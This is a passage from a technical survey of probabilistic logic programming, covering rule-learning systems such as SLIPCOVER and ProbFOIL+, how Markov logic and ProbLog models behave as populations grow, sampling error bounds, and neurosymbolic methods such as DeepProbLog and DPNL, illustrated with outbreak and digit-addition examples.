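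Neural Markov logic networks replace hand-written formulas with more flexible learned functions. Training them still requires inference because, as *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) explains, it needs expectations over all possible worlds.

### Searching for rules

When the rules are unknown too, a learner has to search for them. In Riguzzi's formulation, the learner is given background knowledge, positive and negative examples, and a language bias, which is the user's description of which rules are allowed. It must find a program that makes the positive examples as probable as possible and the negative ones as improbable as possible.

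Bellodi and Riguzzi's system SLIPCOVER illustrates the process. One of their datasets describes a university computer science department, and the goal is to predict who advises whom. The search goes as follows:

1. The user declares which relations may appear in a rule's conclusion and conditions, and whether each argument is a variable or a constant such as "faculty".
2. The system picks a known case at random, such as person 101 advising person 155, and collects the related facts that the bias allows. Replacing the people and courses with variables gives one very long rule, called a bottom clause.
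3. It starts from "B advises A" with probability 0.5 and no conditions, then adds conditions from the bottom clause one at a time. EMBLEM fits the probability of every candidate and computes the log-likelihood of the examples, which serves as the score. With the single condition that B is a professor, the probability becomes 0.109. Only a limited number of the best candidates survive each round, which is why this is called a beam search.
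4. Starting from an empty program, it tries the best rules in order of score. After each addition it fits all the probabilities again, and it keeps the new rule only if the log-likelihood has risen.
5. It adds the rules it found for other relations, fits everything once more, and deletes rules that it never used.

The bottom clause in this example has 18 different conditions, so up to 2^18 (about 262,000) rule bodies can come from one known case. A program can contain any combination of such rules, and SLIPCOVER examines only a tiny fraction of the possible programs.

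The example also shows that the learned probabilities can be hard to interpret. At one point the program has two rules for B advising A, each with probability 0.12. Both require B to be a professor; one also requires A to be at some phase of the degree, and the other requires A to be a student. After EMBLEM fits them together, the log-likelihood rises from −350.01 to −318.17, and the probabilities fall to 0.055 and 0.069. For a pair that meets both sets of conditions, these combine to 1 − 0.945 × 0.931 = 0.12, the same probability each rule had before. If every pair in the data met both sets or neither, probabilities of 0.12 and 0 would fit equally well, so a reader couldn't tell from the separate probabilities which condition matters.

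A reader can't tell from a printed rule how SLIPCOVER treats variables that occur only in the conditions, and the treatment affects the probabilities. In Bellodi and Riguzzi's example about the volcanic island of Stromboli, a release of energy has probability 0.7 and can cause an eruption at a fault with probability 0.6. With two faults, the normal semantics gives the rule two independent chances, so the probability of an eruption is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.588. To save computation, some of their experiments use a simplified semantics that gives the rule one chance however many faults there are, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

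*Inducing Probabilistic Relational Rules from Probabilistic Examples*, by De Raedt, Dries and colleagues, presents ProbFOIL+, which learns from uncertain examples, such as facts extracted from web pages with varying confidence. ProbFOIL+ also takes a language bias, but it builds the program one finished rule at a time. An inner loop starts from a rule without conditions and adds conditions to make it more precise. An outer loop adds the best rule found to the program and stops when the program's overall accuracy no longer improves.

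A rule's score is a smoothed version of precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. For an uncertain example with a target of 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 counts as 0.8 correct and 0.1 incorrect. The smoothing works like adding m imaginary examples with the average target, where the user chooses m.

For each candidate rule, ProbFOIL+ finds the best probability x exactly. With the earlier rules fixed, the prediction for each example increases linearly with x, so the score can peak only at x = 0, at x = 1, or where some example's prediction equals its target. The system needs to check only these points.

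Suppose a rule applies with certainty to three examples with targets 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and there are no other rules or examples. With m = 10, setting the rule's probability x to 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 gives a score of 0.612, 0.621 or 0.614 respectively, so the system picks 0.8. With m = 1, it picks 0.1. Each choice is the exact optimum of the score for that m, so the learned probability depends heavily on m, and neither value is the average target of 0.6.

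This exactness applies to one rule at a time. ProbFOIL+ doesn't revise a rule's probability after adding later rules. SLIPCOVER refits the probabilities of all the rules, but may reach only a local maximum. ProbFOIL+ can safely discard some candidates because adding conditions to a rule can only lower its predictions, which limits how good its refinements can be. Its beam search is not safe in this way, because it may drop a weak rule that would have become the best of all with one more condition.

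Conditions that help only in combination are the hardest to find. Suppose a warning light comes on when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four settings are equally common. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict the light, so neither condition improves the score by itself. A learner that keeps only candidates with an immediate gain will miss the rule, although it is short and perfectly accurate. A wide beam makes this less likely but can't prevent it in every case.

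SLIPCOVER makes another approximation when it scores recursive rules. To score a candidate such as "X is infected if an infected contact transmits to X", it uses the recorded infections for the contacts instead of deriving them with the program. The candidate may therefore score differently on its own than it would in the finished program. Bellodi and Riguzzi say that in their experiments the approximation was often good enough to identify useful rules.

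The systems also differ in how they limit a program's length. ProbFOIL+ requires each new rule to pass a significance test, to keep out rules that contribute little. SLIPCOVER accepts any rule that raises the log-likelihood of the training data, up to a maximum number the user sets. Bellodi and Riguzzi also tried a score that penalises additional parameters, but it gave worse results. A user who wants a short program may therefore have to give up some accuracy.

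Learning rules for Markov logic involves the same trade-offs. *Learning the Structure of Markov Logic Networks* describes a search that adds or refines formulas, finds the best weights for each candidate network, and scores it with a weighted pseudo-likelihood. The search can start with no rules or with rules written by an expert.

Restricting the language makes the search faster. *Lifted Discriminative Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Fadja and Riguzzi, 2019) presents LIFTCOVER, which searches much as SLIPCOVER does but considers only programs that allow lifted inference. It fits their probabilities with EM or a standard gradient method. On 12 datasets, it found solutions similar to or better than SLIPCOVER's in a fraction of the time. Its search is still heuristic, and it can't find programs outside its restricted language, even if they would fit the data well.

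## Whether a learned model holds for a larger population

A health authority that fits the outbreak program to one town will want to use it in other towns, or in the same town after it has grown. The usual guarantees of learning theory assume that the training cases are drawn independently from one source and that new cases come from the same source. Records of 1,000 unrelated patients roughly meet these assumptions. More patients make the estimates more accurate, and adding another 1,000 doesn't change what a given model predicts for the first 1,000.

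Records of connected people are not independent. If Ben's status depends on Ana's, their two records carry less information than two unrelated ones, and often there is only one network to learn from. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, mention an extreme model in which, with probability 1/2, everyone is linked to everyone, and otherwise nobody is linked to anybody. If this probability were unknown, a network of a million people would provide only one observation for estimating it.

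### The same rules in a larger town

The effect of population size is easiest to see if everyone meets everyone and infection passes only one step, from people who had an outside exposure. With exposure probability 0.1 and transmission probability 0.3, each other person infects Ben with probability 0.03. Among n people, his risk is

```
1 − 0.9 × 0.97^(n − 1)
```

The table also gives his risk for a transmission probability of 0.03:

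| People | Risk with transmission 0.3 | Risk with transmission 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.103 |
| 11 | 0.336 | 0.127 |
| 101 | 0.957 | 0.334 |
| 1,001 | 1.000 | 0.955 |

The increase is right if everyone meets everyone, since a gathering of 101 people is riskier than a dinner for two. Jaeger and Schulte accept that dependence on population size often makes a model more expressive. The predictions are wrong when the town grows but each person's number of contacts doesn't. If Ben has ten contacts whatever the size of the town, his one-step risk stays at 0.336.

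Learning from part of a population can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the authority tests 11 of 101 people who all meet one another, and fits the program as if those 11 were the whole population. It should find about 96% of them infected. But if the exposure probability is known to be 0.1, the program for 11 people can't predict an infection rate above 69%, even with a transmission probability of 1, because it leaves out the other 90 people.

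Both columns of the table approach 1, so the transmission probability stops mattering in a large enough population. Weitkämper proves a general version of this in *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming*. A rule is determinate if every variable in its conditions also appears in its conclusion. The transmission rule is not determinate, because Y appears only in its conditions. The paper shows that every probabilistic logic program has a counterpart with only determinate rules. As the population grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two programs give to any event shrinks to zero.

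This happens because almost every pattern of facts turns up somewhere in a large population. As the population grows, it becomes almost certain that some Y had an exposure and transmits to Ben, so the condition "some Y infects Ben" can be dropped. In the determinate program for the one-step outbreak, everyone is infected. With a transmission probability of 0.3, the chance that anyone escapes infection is already below 3% among 301 people.

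It follows that the probability of any query about named people converges as the population grows, and that a probability attached to a non-determinate rule has no influence on the limit. A parameter carefully estimated in a small town may therefore be irrelevant in a large one. The theorem doesn't specify how large the population must be. In the table, a transmission probability of 0.03 needs about ten times as many people as 0.3 to reach the same risk.

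### Weights and attempts to rescale them

In relational logistic regression, the weights multiply counts, so the effect is just as strong. The earlier example had a constant of −3 and a weight of 0.8 per infected contact. If a tenth of Ben's contacts are infected, his risk is 0.10 with ten contacts and 0.99 with a hundred.

For Markov logic, which gives weights to whole formulas, suppose the only formula is "X smokes and counts Y as a friend", for any two different people, with weight w. If Ana doesn't smoke, each of her n − 1 possible friendships contributes a factor of 2 to the total score, 1 for true and 1 for false. If she smokes, each contributes 1 + e^w. The odds that she smokes are therefore

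```
( (1 + e^w) / 2 )^(n − 1)
```

With a weight of 1.10, e^w is 3 and the odds double with every additional person. Ana smokes with probability 0.667 among 2 people and 0.999 among 11. With a weight of 0.18, the probability is 0.52 among 2 people, 0.72 among 11 and 0.9999 among 101. For any positive weight, the probability approaches 1 as the population grows. In *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, Koponen (2025) credits David Poole and others with first showing that a weight can lose its influence in this way.

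Two proposals, adaptive and domain-size aware Markov logic networks, make the weight depend on the size of the population. In the example, one could divide the weight, 1.10, by n − 1. The probability that Ana smokes is then 0.667, 0.637 and 0.634 for 2, 11 and 101 people, and its limit does depend on the original weight. However, if Ana smokes, the probability that she counts Ben as a friend falls from 0.75 to 0.53 and then to 0.50, and this limit is the same for every weight. Koponen reports that *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) found this problem in the examples the proposals were meant to fix.

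Changing the weight cannot always compensate for a change in population size. In a version of Jaeger and Schulte's counterexample, we know that neither Ana nor Ben counts the other as a friend. If they are the only two people, Ana smokes with probability 0.5 whatever the weight. With a third person and a weight of 1.10, the probability is 0.667, which no weight in the two-person model can reproduce.

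Koponen's more basic objection is that nobody has explained what would make one rescaling the right one. She also shows that in models with a single property and no relations between people, the weights keep their influence without rescaling.

Small changes in weights can also have drastic effects. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, study models with one property and one relation, where each formula concerns two people. Suppose an ordered pair adds 0.02 to the exponent of a world's score if both people are infected, 0.01 if neither is, and 0.015 if exactly one is. If a share α of the population is infected, the average contribution per pair is

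```
f(α) = 0.02 α² + 0.01 (1 − α)² + 0.03 α (1 − α)
```

which equals 0.01 + 0.01α and is largest when everyone is infected. As the population grows, the probability that everyone is infected approaches 1. If we raise the weight for "neither" from 0.01 to 0.02, f has equal peaks at 0 and 1, and in the limit either everyone or nobody is infected, with probability 1/2 each. If we instead raise the weight for "exactly one" to 0.02, f still peaks at 1 but is flat there. A few people then stay healthy, their number grows roughly like the logarithm of the population, and the probabilities of some first-order sentences never settle at all.

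Tousinejad and Koponen prove that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can switch a model between these three kinds of behaviour. Weights estimated from data contain some error, so this is a serious problem for predictions about large populations. For this family of models, at least, finding the peaks of f shows which case applies. Dividing all the weights by n removes the instability, but then the weights no longer affect the limiting probability of any first-order sentence.

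### Models that ignore the size of the population

A model is projective if its probabilities for any group of people are the same whether that group is the whole population or part of a larger one. The probabilities must also stay the same when people are renamed. Answering a query about Ana and Ben in a projective model requires grounding the rules only for those two. Projectivity also helps when the population's size is unknown, as with the people who might belong to someone's social network.

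Weitkämper (2022), in *The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions*, compares two ProbLog programs about smoking and friendship. In one, people start smoking with probability 0.2, and friends who smoke may influence them to smoke too. A person smokes with probability 0.2 if alone and 0.2096 if there is one other person, so the program is not projective. The other program reverses the dependence. With some of its facts renamed, it is:

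```
0.3::smokes(X).
0.1::meet_by_chance(X,Y).
friends(X,Y) :- meet_by_chance(X,Y).
0.3::meet_smoking(X,Y).
friends(X,Y) :- meet_smoking(X,Y), smokes(X), smokes(Y).
```

Two smokers are friends with probability 0.37 and any other two people with probability 0.10, regardless of population size. Smoking and friendship are still related, since the probability that Ana smokes rises from 0.30 to 0.44 if she counts Ben as a friend. But the program no longer allows friends to influence whether someone smokes. Influence in either direction is plausible for smoking, but the reversed program for an outbreak would make people seek out contacts because they are infected, which is absurd.

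Jaeger and Schulte give conditions that guarantee projectivity in three languages. In ProbLog, all rules must be determinate. In relational Bayesian networks, no formula may combine influences from a varying number of other objects. In Markov logic, all statements in a formula must contain exactly the same variables, which rules out any formula that links smokes(X) to friends(X,Y). The Markov logic condition is so strict that Jaeger and Schulte leave open whether any natural models meet it.

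### Learning from a random part of the network

With a projective model, one can compute the likelihood of a sample without considering the people outside it. Suppose we pick m people uniformly at random from a town of n and record every fact about them and the relations between them. The proper likelihood of these records is a sum over everything that might be true of the other n − m people. Jaeger and Schulte show that in a projective model this sum equals the likelihood in a town of only m people.

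Next they ask whether learning from a sample gives the same parameters as learning from the whole network. One sample may be unrepresentative, so they consider the average log-likelihood over all possible samples of size m. Under some conditions, the parameters that maximise this average also maximise the likelihood of the full network. For relational Bayesian networks that meet the projectivity condition, this holds if samples contain at least as many people as the largest relation has arguments and no parameter appears in two places.

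Without the condition on parameters, a sample and the full network can give different estimates. Suppose one parameter serves as both the probability of infection and the probability of contact, and in a town of 100 people half are infected and nobody has any contacts. A sample of two people contains two statements about infection and, counting each person paired with themselves, four about contact. On average one of the six is true, so the estimate is 1/6. In the full network, 50 of 10,100 statements are true, so the estimate is about 0.005. It is lower because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people, so statements about contact make up a larger share of the total. With separate parameters, the estimates are 0.5 for infection and 0 for contact, both in the full network and on average across samples.

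Jaeger and Schulte say that the likelihood must meet further regularity conditions for learning from subsamples to be consistent, meaning that the estimates converge on the right values as samples accumulate. People often leave out these conditions when they describe this result. The result also compares the samples with the estimate from the full network, which may be far from the truth, as in the coin-toss example. It doesn't cover ProbLog programs with hidden facts, the case expectation maximisation is meant for, because their likelihood doesn't split up in the required way.

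The sampling assumption may be the hardest to meet. Authorities often find cases by contact tracing, which leads from one infected person to the next and so over-represents people with many contacts. Jaeger and Schulte call such sampling more realistic than a uniform draw, and warn that their likelihood is not appropriate for it.

### Whether projective programs are relational enough

One objection to projective programs is that they remove the reason for using relations. A determinate rule about whether Ben is infected can mention only Ben, so each person is again an independent row in a table.

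*An asymptotic analysis* shows that determinate rules alone can express every projective distribution that a probabilistic logic program can, so more complicated rules don't help. Weitkämper later extended the limitation to every model that computes its statements from independent random facts, whatever logic it uses. If such a model is projective, statements about groups with no member in common are independent. Knowing that Ana is infected then doesn't change the probability that Carla is, although an outbreak model is meant to capture that connection.

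A fact about the whole population, such as `0.5::bad_season`, can make people's infections dependent, as the virus on the bus did. But a program has only finitely many such facts, so it can mix only finitely many infection rates. It therefore can't express a distribution that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for inductive reasoning, in which every number of infected people from 0 to n is equally likely in a population of n people. Under Carnap's distribution, if nine of the first ten people are infected, the next is infected with probability 10/12, or about 0.83.

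Carnap's distribution is nevertheless projective, so the limitation comes from the programs rather than from projectivity. *An asymptotic analysis* cites Jaeger and Schulte's 2020 complete characterisation of projective models. Every such model can be generated by drawing independent random numbers for the population as a whole, for each object, for each pair and so on, and using a fixed function to turn these numbers into facts. For Carnap's distribution, the population's number is the infection rate, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and a person is infected if their own number falls below it. Existing languages offer no general way to write such models.

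Some richer languages cover more of them. Suppose that in every pair of people exactly one beats the other at chess, and each is equally likely to win. An ordinary projective program can't express this, because its random facts may come out the same for both players, and then nothing distinguishes the winner from the loser. Weitkämper points out that programs with several stable models can provably express more. Like the parcel program, they can require exactly one of two outcomes, though they then need a rule for dividing the probability between the two.

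Markov logic is less helpful for learning models that hold for a larger population. Weitkämper finds that every projective Markov logic network with at most two variables per formula can be written as a determinate program with some auxiliary facts.

Another option is to give up exact projectivity and make probabilities depend on proportions instead of counts, as Weitkämper does in his work on relative frequencies. Suppose the log odds of Ben's infection are −3 plus 8 times the share of other people who had an outside exposure, and each person has an exposure with probability 0.1. His risk is 0.142 among 2 people, 0.121 among 11 and 0.102 among 101, with a limit of 0.100. The model is not projective, because shares vary more in small groups, but its predictions change little as a town grows, and the weight still measures the effect of the share exposed. This suits a disease if people meet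 about as many others in a city as in a village, but the stable prediction is wrong if they meet more people in a city.

### Error bounds for one sampled network

In *Relational Marginal Problems*, Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2017) derive error bounds without assuming that the model is projective. They consider one large, fixed network, such as all of Facebook. Someone draws m people uniformly from it and records all relations among them, in order to estimate relational marginals, which are frequencies of formulas in the full network.

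They define these frequencies in two ways. Suppose Ana and Ben are in contact, Ben and Carla are in contact, and only Ana is infected. The formula "if X is in contact with Y, then Y is infected" holds for three of the six ordered pairs of different people, so its frequency under the first definition is 1/2. Under the second, the frequency is the probability that the formula holds in both orders for two people picked at random. This is 1/3, because the formula holds in both orders only for Ana and Carla, who aren't in contact.

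The maximum-entropy distribution with given frequencies over ordered pairs is a Markov logic network. If the population has the same size as the training data, that network's weights are the maximum-likelihood weights. Kuželka and colleagues therefore propose keeping the frequencies and computing new weights for a larger population. In the earlier example, suppose "X smokes and counts Y as a friend" holds for 40% of ordered pairs. The weight that produces this frequency is 0.69 for 2 people, 0.19 for 11 and 0.026 for 101. Only the chosen frequency stays fixed. The probability of smoking rises from 0.60 for 2 people to 0.73 for 11 and 0.79 for 101, so a modeller has to decide which frequencies should stay the same.

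Some frequencies are impossible in a larger population. If three people are all in contact and have blood types A, B and O, then every pair is in contact and has two different types. With a fourth person of one of these types, some pair must share a type. Kuželka and colleagues solve this by enlarging the sample with copies of the people in it, who have the same relations as the originals. This changes the frequencies slightly. For a formula with k variables, the expected difference between the resulting estimate and the true frequency is at most

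```
1 − ((m − k + 1) / m)^(k − 1) + √( (1 + 2 ln 2) / (4 ⌊m/k⌋) )
```

where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. The part before the square root is the cost of copying, and it disappears if the frequencies are known to be safely possible at every size. The bound gives these values:

| People sampled | 2 variables | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.119 | 0.174 | 0.323 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
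| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

A sample of 1,000 people contains almost 500,000 pairs, but the bound treats them as only ⌊1,000/2⌋ = 500 independent ones. This discards less information than it seems to. The frequency of "X and Y are both infected", for example, depends only on how many people are infected, and the sample provides at most 1,000 observations of whether a person is infected. If half of a very large town is infected, the actual expected error for this formula is about 0.013, roughly a third of the bound. Kuželka and colleagues also consider their bounds "rather tight", because a variance formula from 1963 implies nearly the same effective sample size.

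These values bound the average error for one formula. A learner that compares many rules needs a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, under which, with high probability, the errors for all candidates are small at once. A simple version follows from Hoeffding's inequality. One splits the sampled people at random into ⌊m/k⌋ separate groups, which are practically independent if the town is much larger than the sample. For H candidate rules, the chance that any estimated frequency is off by more than ε is then at most

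```
2H × exp(−2 ⌊m/k⌋ ε²)
```

For rules with two variables, limiting the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires data on about 1,500 people for one rule and about 6,500 for 262,000 rules. The amount of data required therefore grows much more slowly than the number of rules searched.

Such bounds are tight enough to use for common properties, but not for rare relations. In a city of a million people with ten contacts each, only one pair in 100,000 is in contact, so the bound of 0.036 for a sample of 1,000 is thousands of times larger than the frequency. The rule "contacts of infected people are infected" holds for at least 99.999% of pairs, however the disease behaves, because every pair not in contact satisfies it automatically. A uniform sample of 1,000 people would contain only about five pairs of contacts. To learn how the infection spreads, the authority would have to sample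 along contacts, which the bounds don't cover.

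## Joining neural networks to probabilistic logic

The rules in the outbreak program can only use facts that someone has written down, but images, sound and text don't come as facts. A neural network can turn the pixels of a handwritten digit into ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A program can then use these probabilities where a modeller would otherwise write numbers by hand.

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) is a language that extends ProbLog with neural predicates, statements whose probabilities are the output of a neural network. Once the network has supplied these probabilities, the program means the same as any other ProbLog program, and the same kind of circuit computes its probabilities.

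### Learning digits from their sums

In the standard example, the system gets two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training data contain the images and the total, but not the individual digits. The program has two lines:

```
nn(classifier, [X], N, [0..9]) :: digit(X,N).
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.
```

The first line works like an annotated disjunction with ten alternatives, except that the network computes new probabilities for every image X. The second line defines the total.

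Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 7, and the second image 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 0. There are four possible pairs:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 7 |

Only one pair sums to 3, so P(sum = 3) = 0.72. If several pairs did, the program would add their probabilities, because the pairs are mutually exclusive.

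*Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) describes how the system trains the network. If the correct total is 3, one round goes as follows:

1. The network computes the digit probabilities for both images.
2. The system turns the logic into a circuit and computes P(sum = 3) = 0.72.
3. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33.
4. The circuit also gives the gradient. P(sum = 3) rises at a rate of 0.9 with the probability that the first digit is a 1, and at a rate of 0.8 with the probability that the second is a 2.
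5. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, carries these rates back through the layers and adjusts the network's weights.

A network normally computes a score for each digit and converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The slope of ln P(sum = 3) with respect to a digit's score is the digit's probability given that total, minus its probability before the total was known. The total therefore acts as an indirect label for each digit. If the total is 3, the first digit must be a 1, so the slope is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the 1 and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for the 7. If the total were 9, the first digit would have to be a 7, and the slopes of ln P(sum = 9) would be −0.8 for the 1 and 0.8 for the 7.

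An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. A total of 3 then leaves four equally probable pairs of digits, but a total of 0 or 18 determines both digits. Examples with extreme totals are therefore the most informative at first.

A short paper also called *DeepProbLog* reports that, in the original 2018 experiment, the single line about addition let the program clearly outperform a purely neural system, which learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The program had an advantage because the programmer supplied the definition of addition, while the neural system had to learn it from examples, but the method is meant to use such knowledge. The trained network classifies single digits, so other programs can reuse it. However, training doesn't check the digits directly, and on some tasks a network can learn wrong digits that still give the right totals, which is called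 a reasoning shortcut.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 also assumes that the two predictions are independent given the images. Suppose two images are blurred, and we can tell only that one shows a 1 and the other a 2. The sum must be 3, but a model that independently gives each image a 0.5 chance of being either digit calculates P(sum = 3) as only 0.5. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *DPNL*, and mention newer models that represent dependencies between the intermediate predictions.

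### Why gradients are hard to approximate

Two four-digit numbers have eight digits, which gives 10^8 combinations. In 3,917 of these, the two numbers add up to 3,916. If every digit still has probability 0.1, the probability of that total is about 0.00004. A system that samples digits from the network's probabilities would need about 25,500 guesses, on average, to reach the right total.

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask whether a system can approximate the gradient without computing exact probabilities. They start from the fact that the gradient is itself a difference between two probabilities:

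```
slope of P(q) with respect to the probability of x
    = P(q | x is true) − P(q | x is false)
```

In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla, Carla's risk is 0.1 if Ana would transmit to her directly and 0.009 if not. The difference, 0.091, is the slope that the circuit gave. Conversely, any method for computing slopes can also compute probabilities. If we add an unrelated fact t, the slope of P(q and t) with respect to P(t) is P(q). Exact gradients are therefore as hard to compute as exact probabilities.

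Approximating gradients is also hard if the approximation must come with a guarantee. Maene and his co-authors prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, keep the relative error below a chosen limit for all formulas unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never gives a false one.

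Hoeffding's inequality makes it easy to bound the absolute error of a gradient estimate, but this is not enough for learning. When every component of the gradient is tiny, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error, but the network learns nothing from it. Karp and Luby's method bounds the relative error, but it requires a list of all the proofs.

Estimating the gradient gets easier as the network becomes more confident. In a test on four-digit addition, estimates from random samples were useless at first but came close to the true gradient after about 700 training steps. Maene and colleagues prove that sampling works once one explanation has most of the probability. On large problems, training may never get that far. For sampling to work in the worst case, the share of facts the network still has wrong must shrink in proportion to 1 over the number of facts. Labelling some of the digits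 by hand is therefore not always enough.

Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only worlds in which the query is true. In the outbreak example, these are the worlds where Carla is infected. Ana would transmit to her directly in 82.6% of them, weighted by probability, compared with 30% of all worlds. The slope of the logarithm of Carla's risk is then

```
0.826 / 0.3 − 0.174 / 0.7 = 2.51
```

which equals 0.091 / 0.0363, as it should. The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the formula, as long as the two percentages differ by at least some fixed amount.

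Finding such worlds is the hard part. WeightME does this with a SAT solver, a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true. The number of calls to the solver grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but a single call can take exponential time, so the guarantee does not contradict the hardness result.

Maene and colleagues tested the estimators on 274 formulas from model-counting competitions and 100 from a dataset about self-driving cars. They measured how well the direction of each estimate matched the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

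| Method | 2021 contest | 2022 contest | 2023 contest | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.784 | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.955 |
| Fuzzy logic (product) | 0.643 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.918 |
| Random guesses, 10,000 samples | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

The fuzzy method multiplies the probabilities of the constraints as if they were independent, which is fast but introduces a bias. In a second test, the researchers tried polynomial-time methods on 33 easier formulas. None of the methods optimised them consistently, although exact solvers handle these formulas without difficulty. None of the solvers used by the approximate methods fully matched the exact compiler's speed. This comparison favours exact methods because the researchers chose formulas that exact solvers can handle. The tests also used random starting probabilities instead of real networks, so they show how the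 estimators perform on hard logic but not how often practical tasks involve it.

### DPNL: searching without a complete circuit

DeepProbLog finds all the ways to reach a total before it computes any probability. DPNL, the method of Valentin and colleagues, instead fixes one digit at a time and checks after each choice whether the answer is already settled. A component called an oracle does this check and returns "yes", "no" or "undecided".

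For the total of 3, DPNL starts with no digits fixed and bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability. If it sets the first digit to 7, the oracle can return "no", because no second digit gives a total of 3. This rules out cases with a combined probability of 0.2 and lowers the upper bound to 0.8. If it sets the digits to 1 and 2, the oracle returns "yes", which raises the lower bound to 0.72. Checking 1 and 0 returns "no" and lowers the upper bound to 0.72, so the two bounds are equal and the answer is exact.

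The search can also stop early. Whenever it stops, it gives an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, as the anytime methods for ProbLog do. For example, if the bounds are 0.72 and 0.8, the midpoint, 0.76, is off by at most 0.04. The hardness result implies that no such search can quickly reach a small relative error on every problem.

A simple oracle is enough for a correct result. It can run the ordinary addition code on the digits fixed so far and return "undecided" if the code needs a missing digit. Returning "undecided" too often wastes time but never makes the answer wrong. A more powerful oracle settles more cases early but takes longer per call.

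In a test that used randomly generated digit probabilities instead of images, DPNL solved sums of numbers with seven or more digits, where ProbLog ran out of time. In computing the probability that a path connects two points in a network, ProbLog was faster than DPNL for networks of up to five points. With seven points, ProbLog ran out of time, and DPNL finished only with its more powerful oracles. A network of the contacts in a town would have far more than seven points.

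Valentin and colleagues also trained networks on images. This table gives the share of correct totals, with the reasoning time per training example in seconds:

| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | DPNL, stopped early | DeepProbLog | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.910 (0.030) | 0.912 (0.006) | 0.910 (0.478) | 0.895 (0.021) |
| 3 | 0.874 (0.478) | 0.864 (0.027) | timed out | 0.771 (0.022) |
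| 4 | 0.832 (6.134) | 0.827 (0.265) | timed out | 0.658 (0.027) |
| 8 | timed out | 0.723 (1.945) | timed out | 0.702 (0.035) |

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to approximate the logical inference. The table shows its "explain" variant. With two-digit numbers, exact DPNL was as accurate as DeepProbLog and about 16 times faster. DPNL's accuracy falls with longer numbers mainly because more digits must be right. If errors are independent, accuracies of 0.910 for four digits and 0.832 for eight both correspond to about 97.7% per digit.

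DPNL's lead over A-NeSI in accuracy is less certain. Valentin and colleagues trained both systems only briefly, and they note that A-NeSI's developers reported an accuracy of 0.926 for four-digit numbers after much longer training. With eight digits, DPNL's accuracy also varied much more between runs than A-NeSI's, with standard deviations of 0.257 and 0.031 respectively.

Addition is also easier than its number of combinations suggests. Adding from right to left, as in school, requires tracking only a carry of 0 or 1, so eight columns involve at most 1,600 cases instead of 10^16. The benchmark therefore tests how well a general system performs without this shortcut.

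DPNL classified 80.8% of the test images correctly and DeepProbLog 43.3% on a task with 11 plant species, 330 training images and a decision tree over three leaf features. Both systems compute exact probabilities, so a difference in software or training must explain most of this gap. REINFORCE, a sampling method, reached 79.6% in less time than DPNL. The problem has only 120 combinations of features, too few for more sophisticated inference to make much difference.

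A Sudoku experiment shows that a correct interval can be useless for learning. The task was to decide whether a 4 × 4 grid of digit images breaks the puzzle's rules. With 0.06 seconds of search per grid, accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. With 0.08 seconds, it was 88%. On 9 × 9 grids, exact search timed out, while the version that stops early reached 75.7%, compared with 72.3% for A-NeSI. Both used a digit classifier trained in advance.

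Other groups run the same kind of computation on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Valentin and colleagues, KLAY rearranges circuits so that a GPU can evaluate many parts at once, Lobster compiles whole logic programs to run on GPUs, and Dolphin moves only the probabilities and gradients to the GPU.

### Outputs that cannot break a rule

Besides helping the network learn, the rules can restrict what the combined system outputs, regardless of how well the training went.

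Suppose a network judges from a medical file whether a person is infected, with probability 0.6, and independently whether the file names a source of infection, with probability 0.5. As before, the health authority forbids reports of an infection without a source. A constraint layer sets the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.7:

| Infected | Source | Before | After |
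|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| yes | no | 0.30 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| no | no | 0.20 | 0.29 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 system by Kareem Ahmed and others that builds hard logical constraints of this kind into networks for prediction tasks. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, as long as it gives some probability to at least one permitted output. Enforcing the rule can make the output worse. In the table, it lowers the probability of infection from 0.6 to 0.43, which is a mistake if the person is infected and the file omits the source.

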